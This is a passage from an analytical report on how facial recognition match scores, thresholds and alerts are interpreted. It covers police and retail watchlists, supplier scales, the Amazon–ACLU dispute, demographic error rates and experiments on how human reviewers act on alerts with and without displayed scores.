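The length of the watchlist also affects how often an alert is right. The National Physical Laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people who pass the camera when the watchlist has 18,000 images, and one for every 57,000 when it has 1,800. If the same five listed people still passed the camera, alerts scoring between 55 and 60 would be right about half the time with the shorter list, instead of a tenth of the time. This improvement depends on keeping the listed people who are likely to pass the camera. If a force removed nine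 in ten names at random, it would lose correct and false alerts in about the same proportion, and the remaining alerts would be no more reliable.

Live facial recognition in Essex recently produced 173 alerts from more than 353,000 faces, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). That is about five alerts per 10,000 faces, compared with 6.5 in the invented example. Officers intervened after 143 of the alerts and made 57 arrests.

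The same figures include no false alerts, which is surprising. At one per 5,700 people, there should have been about 62, and even at one per 57,000, about six. The force may have used a very short watchlist, or Corsight may have improved its software. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the claim to a company announcement. It is also hard to see how anyone could confirm that the 30 alerts that led to no intervention were correct. OSAC warns that not every alert in real use can be confirmed as correct or false, because an operator may reject a correct one and officers may fail to identify the person.

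### One number on several scales

Even a worker who knew the base rate would need to know which product produced the score. The National Physical Laboratory has tested three suppliers' software on images of the same 401 volunteers, and the thresholds differ widely. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the Cognitec results, and its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the Idemia results.

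| Software | Images tested | Threshold | People in the database correctly matched | False matches for people not in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | Still photographs | 0.9 | 91.9% | None |
| Idemia | Still photographs | 3,500 | 100% | None |
| Corsight | Street video | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |

Street video is harder to match than still photographs, so the table does not fairly compare Corsight with the other two. It does show that a score means little without its scale. With Idemia's software, about 95% of correct matches scored above 7,727. A guard who knew that might dismiss a score of 4,500 as weak, although no false match in the test scored above 3,052.

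Organisations can mix up scales as well. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed Essex Police had promised to set their threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. That figure came from tests of NEC's software, which Essex does not use. If a police force can apply one supplier's number to another's scale in a written policy, a security guard can make the same mistake at the end of a shift.

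Differences between the scores of commercial cloud services are less obvious, because several of these services give scores that look like percentages. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) compared five such services on photographs of celebrities and athletes. Each service spread its scores differently, so the researchers had to rescale the scores before combining them. They set the typical score for photographs of two different people to 0 and the typical score for two photographs of the same person to 1.

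A supplier can also change what its own scores mean. Knott and colleagues tested Amazon's service in 2022 and again in 2024, and found it had become more accurate. They ran the 2024 version on the 2022 photographs to check whether easier pictures explained the improvement, but it remained. They concluded that Amazon had probably changed the model. A worker who had spent those two years learning to interpret the old scores would have had to start again, and might not have known that the scores had changed.

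### The picture and the person in it

The same score from the same product can mean different things. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the range of scores shifts with image quality, both for pairs of images that show the same person and for pairs that don't, so an organisation may need to adjust its threshold to suit its images. For example, a low score from a camera in a dim doorway may be close to the highest that camera produces for a correct match.

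In the Corsight test, the share of listed people detected at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The conditions may not explain the whole difference, because more Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day and the software was best at detecting Black men. Biometric Update reports that University of Cambridge researchers found that, at the same threshold, the software identified just over half of the people on the watchlist. If the system in the invented example detected 50% of listed people instead of 90%, only 56% of its alerts would be right.

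Demographic differences can be even larger. In the Cognitec test, the National Physical Laboratory counted how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match scoring 0.8 or more. This happened in 0.04% of searches for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The figure was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

To see how this affects the meaning of a score, suppose that one search in 100 is for someone who is in the database, and that the software finds 95% of those people whatever their ethnicity or sex (both figures are invented). A match scoring 0.8 or more would be right 96% of the time for a White person and 9% of the time for a Black woman. British police used this software to search a national database and review lists of candidates, not to send alerts from a watchlist camera. But a frontline worker who saw "0.8"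 beside both faces could not tell from the score that one match was far less likely to be right.

A calibrated probability could correct this only by taking ethnicity and sex into account. An officer would then see different percentages for a White man and a Black woman with identical scores, which would be accurate but very hard to defend to either of them. A stricter threshold avoids the problem more simply, but the software then misses more of the people it should find. At 0.9, Cognitec's software made no false matches in any group, but its misses included 13% of Black volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers.

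Choosing a better algorithm may be the best solution. Idemia's software made no mistakes at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, at least on good photographs. The Home Office says in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that it has bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and that police have reissued their training on manual safeguards.

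When Corsight's software runs on live cameras with a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory would expect false alerts for about 0.27% of Black women who pass, above the College of Policing's usual limit of 0.1%. No White volunteer set off a false alert at that setting. At 55, the Laboratory classes the software as equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three volunteers set off false alerts at 55, all of them Black or Asian, and three people are too few to show whether a difference exists.

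According to Biometric Update, Essex Police had used a threshold of 55 since August 2024. The force kept it after taking advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser during its pause in deployments. He advised against going below 50 other than in exceptional cases, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. That is a sensible way to review a threshold, but it does not make an alert at 56 equally reliable for everyone who might trigger one.

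### What Amazon meant by 80%

A public argument in 2018 showed how easily people could misunderstand each other about a score. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, reported a test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, in *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018). Its staff used the service to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. They left the "confidence threshold" at its default of 80%, and the service matched 28 members with photographs of other people.

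Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. WHYY's *Facial recognition software wrongly identifies 28 lawmakers as crime suspects* quotes a spokeswoman who considered a setting of 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying individuals. She told The New York Times (2018) that Amazon recommended 95% for police. A day later, the company recommended 99% in a blog post quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

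The ACLU reasonably replied that Amazon's own website showed an 80% setting for checking an employee's face against a work badge, which means identifying a person rather than an object such as a chair. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that in June 2017 Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had published instructions for searching arrest photographs with the threshold at 85%. A police force that followed Amazon's published advice could therefore have used 85%, 95% or 99%, depending on when it read it.

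Amazon was right that a stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*, the company ran a similar test at 99%, with more than 30 times as many faces, and misidentified no members of Congress. But a search for people who are not in the database can only measure false matches. Amazon's test did not measure how many wanted people the 99% setting would miss, so a police force could not use it to judge whether 99% was a good choice.

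Neither side dwelt on what the test implied about the score. If a score of 80% meant an 80% chance of a correct match, at least four in five matches should have been right. The ACLU reported 28 matches and all were wrong, presumably because no member of Congress was among the arrest photographs. If the person being searched for isn't in the database, every match is false, whether it scores 80% or 99%.

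### A percentage that looks like a probability

Some journalists who covered the dispute mistook the score for a measure of certainty or accuracy. Suppe (2018), in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*, wrote in USA Today that the test counted matches at "80 percent certainty or more". iTnews' *Amazon's face ID tool mismatched members of Congress to mugshots* described the same matches as having at least 80% accuracy. The New York Times more carefully called the figure a similarity score.

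The two reporters are hard to blame. Amazon called the number "confidence" and put a percent sign after it, and in ordinary English someone who is 80% confident expects to be right about four times in five. The reporters had hours to think about the number, could phone the company and already knew the matches were wrong, whereas a shop worker has a few seconds and doesn't know whether the match is wrong.

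The Washington Post's 2025 investigation of facial recognition in American policing found that a police report had called a result a "100% match". No face recognition result can establish identity with certainty. In practice, only two copies of the same photograph would get the highest possible cosine score, and even then the name attached to the photograph might be wrong.

The officer may not have been reading a score. People also say "100%" when they feel sure, and an officer who had seen only a photograph and a name could have written it. If so, hiding the score would not have prevented the mistake, and a visible score of 88 might have made the officer more cautious. If the number did come from a screen, the software had made a guess look like proof. The phrase alone doesn't show which happened, so it is weaker evidence for withholding scores than it seems.

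Nobody seems to have published a direct test of what ordinary people think a similarity percentage on a face alert means when it hasn't been explained to them. Mueller and colleagues explained their rescaled scores to volunteers beforehand, and Kokje and colleagues told theirs which percentages counted as a match. That made sense, because both teams wanted to know whether people could use a score they understood, but their results don't show how a new employee would interpret "82%" without an explanation.

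### Base rates, ratios and words

Research in medicine and law suggests how she might interpret it. People often ignore the base rate even when they are told it. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The answer is about 2%, because the test would flag about 50 healthy people for every sick one. Only 11 of the 60 said so, and the most common answer was 95%.

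A face alert poses the same problem with less information. The doctors were given both numbers and only had to combine them. A shop worker who sees a score doesn't know how many listed people come into the shop or how often innocent customers reach that score, so she couldn't work out how likely the alert is to be right even if she were good at the arithmetic.

People reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, such as "9 of 41 alerts were right". In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students 15 problems of this type. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used probabilities and in 46% when they used counts. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined many such experiments and found lower success rates in both formats,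 about 4% with probabilities and 24% with counts.

Counts help a good deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. These results slightly understate how well people would understand a well-designed alert, because participants had to calculate the answer themselves. A supplier could do the calculation and show the worker only the result, such as "Of the last 41 alerts like this one, 9 were right." As with any calibrated display, the worker can rely on that figure only if the shop has checked enough similar alerts.

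Likelihood ratios appeal to suppliers because they describe the strength of a match without needing the base rate. Forensic scientists in Britain use them in court, often translating them into words. On one widely used scale, a ratio between 1 and 10 is "weak or limited" support, 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong" and 10,000 to 1,000,000 is "very strong".

That scale would be badly misleading for the invented camera. Alerts just above the threshold have a ratio of about 560, so the screen would say "moderately strong support" for a match that is wrong 78% of the time. The phrase correctly describes the evidence, and a court can weigh it with the other evidence in the case. But a worker who reads "moderately strong" will probably take it as a judgment about the customer.

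Words at the bottom of the scale can mislead in the other direction. In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) found that people who read that an expert's evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt tended to become less convinced of guilt, when the evidence should have made them slightly more convinced. A guard who sees "weak match" may similarly conclude that the system has cleared the customer. That error would usually be harmless in a shop, because most weak alerts are false anyway, but it could matter a great deal for a police officer looking for a missing child.

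None of these experiments involved faces, which limits how far their results apply to staff handling alerts. Jurors and medical students had only the numbers or words to go on, whereas a worker also has two photographs, and an obvious mismatch may influence her more than any percentage. On the other hand, the participants could reread the question. It seems safe to assume that staff who receive an unexplained percentage will often treat it as the chance that the alert is right, but they may still look at the faces before acting on it.

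A manager could find out in a few minutes how her staff read the score by asking each of them how many of 100 alerts marked "80%" they would expect to be right. Anyone who answers "80" has read the score as a probability. Someone who understands the score would first ask how many people on the watchlist come into the shop, because the answer depends on that.

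## How people act on alerts that carry no score

A worker who receives an alert without a score knows that the system found a match and can compare the faces herself. Researchers have measured how well people compare faces without help and how a computer's yes-or-no answer changes their judgement. There is much less evidence on what officers and shop staff do when they receive a real alert.

### Comparing faces without help

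White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the output of commercial software. The software compared each photograph from a set of Australian passport applications with more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar faces. Participants had to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, pick the right face. They saw no scores, and the researchers shuffled the faces so that their order did not reveal the software's ranking.

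Half the lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant, often taken years before. In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants, 41% of adolescents and young adults, and 39% of children. In the second, everyone had to answer within 18 seconds. Forty-eight untrained people were right 47.6% of the time. The 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job did about as well, at 48.1%, while seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%.

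These scores are worse than they look, because the applicant was missing from half the lists. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching a single fraud. The officers checked about 60 lists a day, but those with more years in the job were no more accurate. Individual scores for passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%.

An alert shows one candidate instead of eight, which gives a worker fewer ways to go wrong. But the software still picks that candidate as the closest face in a large collection. White and colleagues suggest that their participants did badly partly because the software searched over a million faces, and so found more convincing look-alikes than earlier researchers had found by hand. A shop that lengthens its watchlist can expect false alerts to become more frequent and harder to reject.

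The specialists did better because they chose the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say he wasn't. A shop that hired people with their skills might therefore accuse fewer innocent customers without catching more of the people on its watchlist.

The experiment by Edakoth and colleagues comes closer to an alert, because its untrained volunteers judged one pair at a time. Besides wrongly accepting 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, they made the opposite mistake more often, recognising only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person. (At one point the paper's discussion has the detection of false matches falling by more than half at the strictest setting. The results show a fall from 91.5% to 79%. What more than doubled was the share of false matches that volunteers accepted.)

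The 67% is probably an underestimate. The researchers chose the same-person pairs with the lowest scores above their strictest band and counted "I am not sure" as "different". Nine of every twelve pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different". The false matches were also the hardest in each band, so volunteers would probably have rejected more of the typical ones.

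As a rough calculation, suppose a shop worker checks 100 alerts, of which 69 are correct, as on the busier day in the earlier example. If she performed like these volunteers on the strictest band, she would accept 46 of the correct alerts and about seven of the 31 false ones. Compared with acting on every alert, she would approach about 24 fewer innocent people but miss 23 people on the watchlist. Her check would help slightly if the shop considered the two mistakes equally bad, and a great deal if it considered a wrongful approach four times as bad.

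### The pull of the word "same"

Unlike the volunteers in that experiment, a worker with an alert knows what the software decided, and knowing its decision draws people towards it. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled as the same person or two different people, as a passport gate might label them. Carragher and Hancock explain that the labels came from an invented system, which was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. In all three experiments, volunteers were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs.

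*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction to ignore the labels didn't remove the effect. After volunteers completed a first round in which every label was right and they received feedback on their answers, they relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when wrong ones appeared. A guard whose first fifty alerts all prove correct may also rely on later alerts more and make more mistakes when they are wrong, although in a shop he will often get no feedback.

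The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that labels change how much resemblance people require to call two faces a match, but not how carefully they look. Labels changed the criterion (c) but had no clear effect on sensitivity (d′). For middling answers, the shift was equal to a full step on the seven-point scale, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to the same person. Fysh and Bindemann suspected instead that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, a supplier could reduce the effect by making the word "match" smaller or delaying it for a second or two, but such changes to the screen would do little about a shift in criterion.

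Stated distrust didn't stop the labels from swaying people. Before the test, Howard and colleagues asked some volunteers whether they trusted a computer to identify a person, and others whether they trusted another human to do it. Only 8% distrusted the computer and 18% distrusted the human, but the labels swayed both groups equally. A guard who calls the system useless may still lean towards its answer.

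The labels in that experiment were right only half the time, and the volunteers knew nothing about their accuracy. Carragher and Hancock wanted something closer to a modern system, so they started with a real algorithm. It classified all 168 pairs in their test correctly, leaving no errors for people to catch, so they assigned wrong answers to the pairs whose scores were closest to the algorithm's decision threshold.

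In experiment 1a, 53 volunteers judged half the pairs alone, then the other half with the system's answer, "same" or "different", shown below the faces. They knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time and that they should correct it when it was wrong. Another 46 worked alone throughout, to show how much people change just by continuing the task.

Only the "same" answers resemble alerts, since a watchlist camera sends no alert when it finds no match. If we subtract the change among the volunteers who worked alone, the answer "same" made people about 12 percentage points more likely to accept a pair of faces, whether or not both showed the same person. The figure for pairs showing different people rests on only two pairs, so it could easily be too high or too low, but the pattern fits the change in criterion that Howard and colleagues found.

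Whether this pull does good or harm depends on how many alerts are correct. If we add 12 points to both rates for the worker with 100 alerts, she approaches about eight more people from the watchlist and four more innocent customers. On the quieter day, when only 31 of 100 alerts are correct, she approaches about four more people from the watchlist and eight more innocent customers. These figures combine two experiments that used different faces, so they illustrate the problem better than they measure it. An unscored alert has the same effect on her on both days, because she can't tell from the screen which kind of day it is.

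### Rejecting the right answer

Automation bias is one problem, but people also sometimes reject the system's advice when it is correct. In experiment 1a, people were right 75.5% of the time without help and 83.5% of the time with the system's help. They would have been right 97.6% of the time if they had always followed the system.

Much of the shortfall must have come from rejecting correct answers. The average volunteer made about 14 mistakes in the 84 pairs judged with the system's help. The system made only two, so even someone who accepted both wrong answers must have rejected about 12 correct ones. The table gives the same calculation for the other experiments by Carragher and Hancock that used an accurate system and showed only "same" or "different".

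| Experiment | System's mistakes in 84 pairs | People right without help | People right with help | People's mistakes in 84 pairs with help | Of these, correct answers rejected (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, accuracy stated | 2 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 14 | 12 |
| 2a, accuracy stated | 6 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 13 | 7 |
| 2b, accuracy not stated | 6 | 74.3% | 81.2% | 16 | 10 |
| 3, system wrong on easy pairs | 8 | 75.3% | 82.9% | 14 | 6 |
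| 3, system wrong on hard pairs | 8 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 14 | 6 |

People made about 14 mistakes whether the system made two or eight. The groups were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but the better system did not lead to visibly better decisions. If a shop replaced a system that was right 90% of the time with one that was right 98% of the time, it might lose most of the improvement when staff review the alerts.

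The table counts both rejected "same" answers and rejected "different" answers, but only rejected "same" answers have an equivalent in a shop. The volunteers leaned towards "different" in every experiment, so they probably rejected correct "same" answers more often than correct "different" ones. In a shop, each correct "same" answer they rejected would be a person on the watchlist whom the worker decided to leave alone.

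Experiment 3 tested whether people would catch obvious errors. For one group, the researchers made the system wrong on pairs that 89% to 99% of people judge correctly when working alone. They expected this group to do better than the system, since volunteers only had to correct the obvious mistakes and accept the system's other answers. Instead, the group did worse, with a d′ of 2.27 compared with the system's 2.62. When the system mislabelled an easy pair, some people who would otherwise have judged the pair correctly accepted the wrong label.

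So the same volunteers trusted the system when it was wrong and doubted it when it was right. Both can happen when people go by how sure they feel. Someone who finds two faces hard to judge will tend to accept the computer's answer, right or wrong, and someone who feels sure will overrule it. This strategy works only if people are usually right when they feel sure, and Carragher and Hancock cite research in which people had only moderate insight into their own ability with faces.

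The results fit this explanation. Correct answers from the system helped most on the hardest pairs, and wrong answers did more harm on hard pairs than on easy ones. Volunteers who were better at comparing faces gained just as much from the system's help as the others did. A shop that picked staff who are good with faces would probably get better decisions, but those staff would probably be no better at knowing when to believe the alert.

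Some people did outperform the system, although the averages don't show it. In an experiment by Kokje and colleagues with 94 volunteers, mostly students in Germany, between 30 and 40 were more accurate than the system, depending on what they had heard about it. But 30 volunteers also beat it on the pairs they judged without help. Their success probably came mostly from their eyesight, or from luck over 48 pairs, rather than from skilful use of the advice.

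### What people believe about the system

That experiment mainly tested whether a system's reputation changes how people use it. Each volunteer judged 48 pairs of faces with no advice and three further sets of 48 with advice. Kokje and colleagues told them that the advice in one set came from a system that was 95% accurate and in another from one that was 70% accurate, and gave no figure for the third. In fact, all the advice came from Facenet, a freely available face recognition model that was right for about 93% of the pairs, and its real mistakes were included.

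Among the three sets with advice, volunteers did best when they had no figure and worst when they believed the system was 70% accurate, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Advice they believed was 70% accurate wasn't clearly better than no advice. In each set, volunteers were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and they did worse on those pairs than without help. Only 14 pairs carried wrong advice, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

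These experiments give some idea of what happens when a supplier advertises its system as "99.98% accurate". Neither a flattering figure nor a poor one clearly changed how well people used the advice. However, nobody saw a figure as close to perfect as 99.98%, which might have a stronger effect than 95%.

People may learn more about how reliable a system is from using it than from being told its accuracy. In experiments 2a and 2b, Carragher and Hancock gave some volunteers a system that was right only 54.8% of the time. One group knew this figure, and the other heard only that the system would be right on "most" pairs, which was barely true. Anyone who followed every answer would have done little better than chance, but neither group's accuracy changed significantly. It went from 73.9% to 73.6% among volunteers who knew the figure and from 76.0% to 75.0% among those who didn't. Carragher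 and Hancock conclude that people can judge to some extent how good a system is by working with it.

The result is relevant to watchlists because 45% of the pairs this poor system called "same" showed different people. That is between the 31% and 69% of alerts that were false in the example of the busier and quieter days, so it is reassuring that people given such answers didn't follow them blindly.

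However, the volunteers saw 84 answers in one sitting, many of them plainly wrong. A shop with a dozen alerts a week would take seven weeks to receive that many, and several employees would share them. The false alerts would also involve close look-alikes, so a worker wouldn't notice the mistake and would learn little about the system from it.

People also differ in how much they trust machines in general. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which volunteers who trusted automation more gained more from a system's help with face matching. This is to be expected when the system is better than the person, because deferring to it then improves her results. But an employer who chose reviewers for their trust in the system would get people less inclined to catch its errors, which is what reviewers are there to do.

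### When mistakes are rare

In most experiments, participants see equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. At a passport gate, nearly everyone is who they claim to be, so reviewers may stop expecting impostors. White and colleagues mention an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and they expect real reviewers to miss more frauds than their participants did.

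Kokje and colleagues tested how the proportion of different-person pairs affected face matching by 78 volunteers, who saw the answers of Facenet, a face-recognition system, throughout. Half the pairs in one set of 40 showed different people, compared with 10% and 5% in the other two sets. Nobody told the volunteers that the proportion changed. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the sets. In all three, they were worse at judging different-person pairs than same-person pairs, and they leaned more towards answering "same" when different-person pairs were rare.

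This result rests on too few pairs to settle much. The set with 5% different-person pairs contained only two of them, and Facenet was wrong about one, so the result depends heavily on how alike those faces were. Earlier experiments without a computer's advice had mixed results. Papesh and Goldinger found in 2014 that people missed more mismatches when these were rare, while two other teams found no effect on accuracy. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger, unlike the other teams, told people after each answer whether they were right. When most pairs match, this feedback gives people a good reason to keep answering "same".

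If almost all of a watchlist worker's alerts are correct, as Facewatch's advertised figure could be taken to mean, she is in the border guard's position and may stop checking them. If half are false, she has frequent errors to remind her to check. In the second experiment by Kokje and colleagues, between 3% and 10% of Facenet's "same" answers were wrong, so the experiment is more relevant to the first situation than the second.

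### From the laboratory to the street

The closest thing to a test with real alerts comes from London, where Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments of live facial recognition. Their 2019 report describes how officers responded to 42 matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and decided to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight had been correctly matched to the watchlist and 14 had not.

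Nobody checked the identities of the people behind the 16 rejected matches. But even if all 16 were false, officers accepted 14 of 30 false matches, or 47%. Untrained volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the hardest false matches.

Automation bias may explain part of that gap. Poorer images and the rush to catch someone who is walking away would account for more of it. Most of the laboratory volunteers had no time limit, and even those tested by White and colleagues had 18 seconds, long enough for a customer to walk about 25 metres. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers to agree with a system more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one.

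But the officers also had a different task from the volunteers, who had to say whether two photographs showed the same person. Officers had to decide whether to stop someone, and they could use the stop to check the match. The officers who questioned Shaun Thompson doubted that he was the man they wanted, and might have answered "different" or "not sure" in a laboratory, but they stopped him anyway. If officers regard a stop as a harmless check, they will accept weak matches however well they compare faces, and innocent people will bear the burden.

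Shop staff can't check a match as easily, because they can't demand identification. A worker who asks a customer to leave has already treated the match as proved, which might make her more careful than a police officer. She may also reject an alert because she is afraid to confront someone the system describes as violent, while a guard who expects praise for catching thieves may accept one to earn it. Carragher and Hancock's experiments can't show which of these pressures would be stronger, because they paid each volunteer £2.50 and a wrong answer had no consequences for anyone.

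A worker can also learn more from a live customer than from a photograph, because she can see him from several angles, notice his height or a scar, and look again. This should help her reject some false alerts. But she also has to pick out the right person, and she may compare the photograph with the wrong customer, as the companies say happened to Warren Rajah. None of the laboratory experiments could produce that mistake, because volunteers saw only photographs.

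Using volunteers instead of professionals matters less than one might think. Carragher and Hancock accept that people working for a small payment may take the task less seriously than professionals do, but they point out that many professionals are only average at comparing faces, even when they have an incentive to do well. The passport officers in the experiment by White and colleagues were no better than students, and a shop worker has probably had less practice than the officers or the examiners.

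More recent police figures are weaker evidence of officers' judgement. Essex Police intervened after 83% of their recent alerts, compared with 62% of the matches in London. Essex officers may have trusted the system more, or the system may have been right more often. The published totals don't show whether officers rejected the other alerts, lost sight of the person or had some other reason for not acting. Arrest counts can't resolve this, because police may have no reason to arrest someone who was correctly matched.

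It is also unclear whether these alerts carried scores, and an operator who saw one could have passed on her impression of it to the officers outside. The London and Essex figures therefore show how officers responded to alerts in practice, but not how much of that response was due to a missing score.

There seems to be no public count of how shop staff act on alerts. Facewatch's app asks staff to mark each alert as a match or no match, so the company should be able to work out how often they reject one. If it kept the images from a random 1,000 of the nearly 300,000 alerts it sent in the first half of 2026, a specialist who hadn't seen the staff's answers could judge them again. The company could then estimate how often the specialist and the staff disagreed, to within about three percentage points.

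## Whether a displayed score improves decisions

Several research teams have directly tested whether match scores help by showing them to some people, hiding them from others and comparing their decisions. They used volunteers in place of officers and shop staff, and had them judge pairs of faces. In most of these experiments, scores changed how confident people were, or which answer they leaned towards, more than how often they were right.

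### A score beside the answer

The simplest change to an alert is to keep the word "match" and add the score. Carragher and Hancock tested this with their simulated system, which was right 97.6% of the time. The 48 volunteers saw a score beside each of the system's answers, such as "0.75 (same)", and knew that the threshold for a match was 0.50. Their accuracy was 76.2% without the system's help and 86.6% with it. In the earlier version, which showed only "same" or "different", accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%.

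The improvement was 2.4 percentage points larger with scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carragher and Hancock conclude that performance did not depend on whether people saw scores. But by a rough calculation from their published figures, the true effect of adding scores could be anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 5.5. The two versions also used different people at different times, so people were not randomly assigned to see scores.

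There was no sign that scores made the improvement smaller, although Carragher and Hancock had expected this. They thought people would overrule more answers close to the threshold, which would lower accuracy because the system was nearly always right.

The scores gave these volunteers an unusually good chance of catching the system's mistakes. In each set of 84 pairs, the system made two mistakes, which scored 0.45 and 0.55. The nearest correct answers scored 0.42 and 0.58. Anyone who reversed the system's answers for the two scores closest to 0.50 and accepted the rest would have got every pair right. The volunteers could not know exactly which scores to distrust, but they made about 11 mistakes each, so they must have rejected at least nine correct answers.

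Kokje and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because each of their 75 volunteers worked both with and without scores. Each volunteer judged 160 pairs and always saw the system's answer, "match" or "mismatch". For half the pairs, they also saw a similarity percentage. Accuracy was 1.13% higher with the percentage, or roughly one extra right answer in 90 pairs. The gain was statistically significant, but it came entirely from pairs the system got right. When the system was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, though that difference could be due to chance.

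Whether such a score helps overall therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. The odds that Kokje and colleagues report can be turned into percentages for a typical volunteer and a typical pair:

| System's answer | Chance of a right decision without the percentage | With the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Wrong | 70% | 64% |

If both effects are real, showing the percentage does more harm than good when more than about one answer in eight is wrong. In the experiment, one in 13 was wrong, but among a watchlist camera's alerts it could easily be one in three. The second row is very uncertain, though, because each volunteer saw only six wrong answers with the percentage and six without it, and half of those were wrong "mismatch" answers, which would never reach a shop worker's phone.

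The percentage also made people's answers more certain. They chose "definitely" more often and "likely" less often, by about as much when the system was wrong as when it was right. But in ratings after each block of pairs, they did not report feeling more confident or finding the advice more useful. A shop worker affected in the same way might deal more firmly with a customer without realising that the number was part of the reason.

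Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, tested whether a displayed score affects trust. Thirty-six people judged pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different" and rated how much they trusted each label. In one of two blocks, they also saw a dissimilarity score, where a higher number means the faces are less alike. In each block, 25 same-person pairs were wrongly labelled "different".

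| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the label was right | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Right answers when the label was wrong | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Trust in right labels (out of 100) | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Trust in wrong labels (out of 100) | 45.8 | 45.6 |

No difference between the two columns was statistically significant. Even without a score, people trusted the wrong labels less, presumably because they could see that the faces were alike.

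Ng's experiment doesn't show whether scores help people reject false alerts, so its result is less damaging to the case for scores than it seems. All the wrong labels in the analysis were "different", and Ng gave them to the same-person pairs that the software found least alike. Their high dissimilarity scores supported the wrong label, so nobody could have used the scores to spot the mistake. On a watchlist camera, the equivalent error is a listed person who walks past without setting off an alert.

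### A score in place of the answer

A screen can also show the score without the word "match". Mueller and colleagues showed 54 volunteers only a score, after explaining that the threshold was 0.5, and showed 56 others only "match" or "mismatch". Each volunteer rated 160 pairs on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They rated each pair first without help, then again immediately with the score or label. They knew that about one pair in ten showed different people, and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

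Seeing a score and seeing only "match" or "mismatch" improved sensitivity (d′) by almost the same amount, but people who saw only the label were more inclined to answer "same" (a difference in criterion, c). A shop that considers wrongly approaching someone worse than missing an offender would prefer the weaker tendency among people who saw scores.

It is less clear that the scores caused the difference. The second group took part after the first, so again assignment was not random. The difference also appeared in the ratings people gave without help. Mueller and colleagues reasonably suggest that repeated "match" answers taught people to expect a match, and that this habit carried over to the unaided ratings. The second group's leaning grew quickly in the early trials and then levelled off, while the first group's grew more slowly.

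Another 111 people judged the same faces without hearing about any system. Their tendency to answer "same" was stronger than that of people who saw scores, and not measurably weaker than that of people who saw "match" or "mismatch". The verdicts may therefore not have caused this tendency. People may develop it anyway when most pairs match, and seeing scores may have reduced it.

The clearest effect of the score was on how far people moved their ratings after seeing it. Mueller and colleagues measured each move as a share of the largest move possible in that direction:

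if the rating rises: change = (new − old) / (6 − old)

if the rating falls: change = (new − old) / (old − 1)

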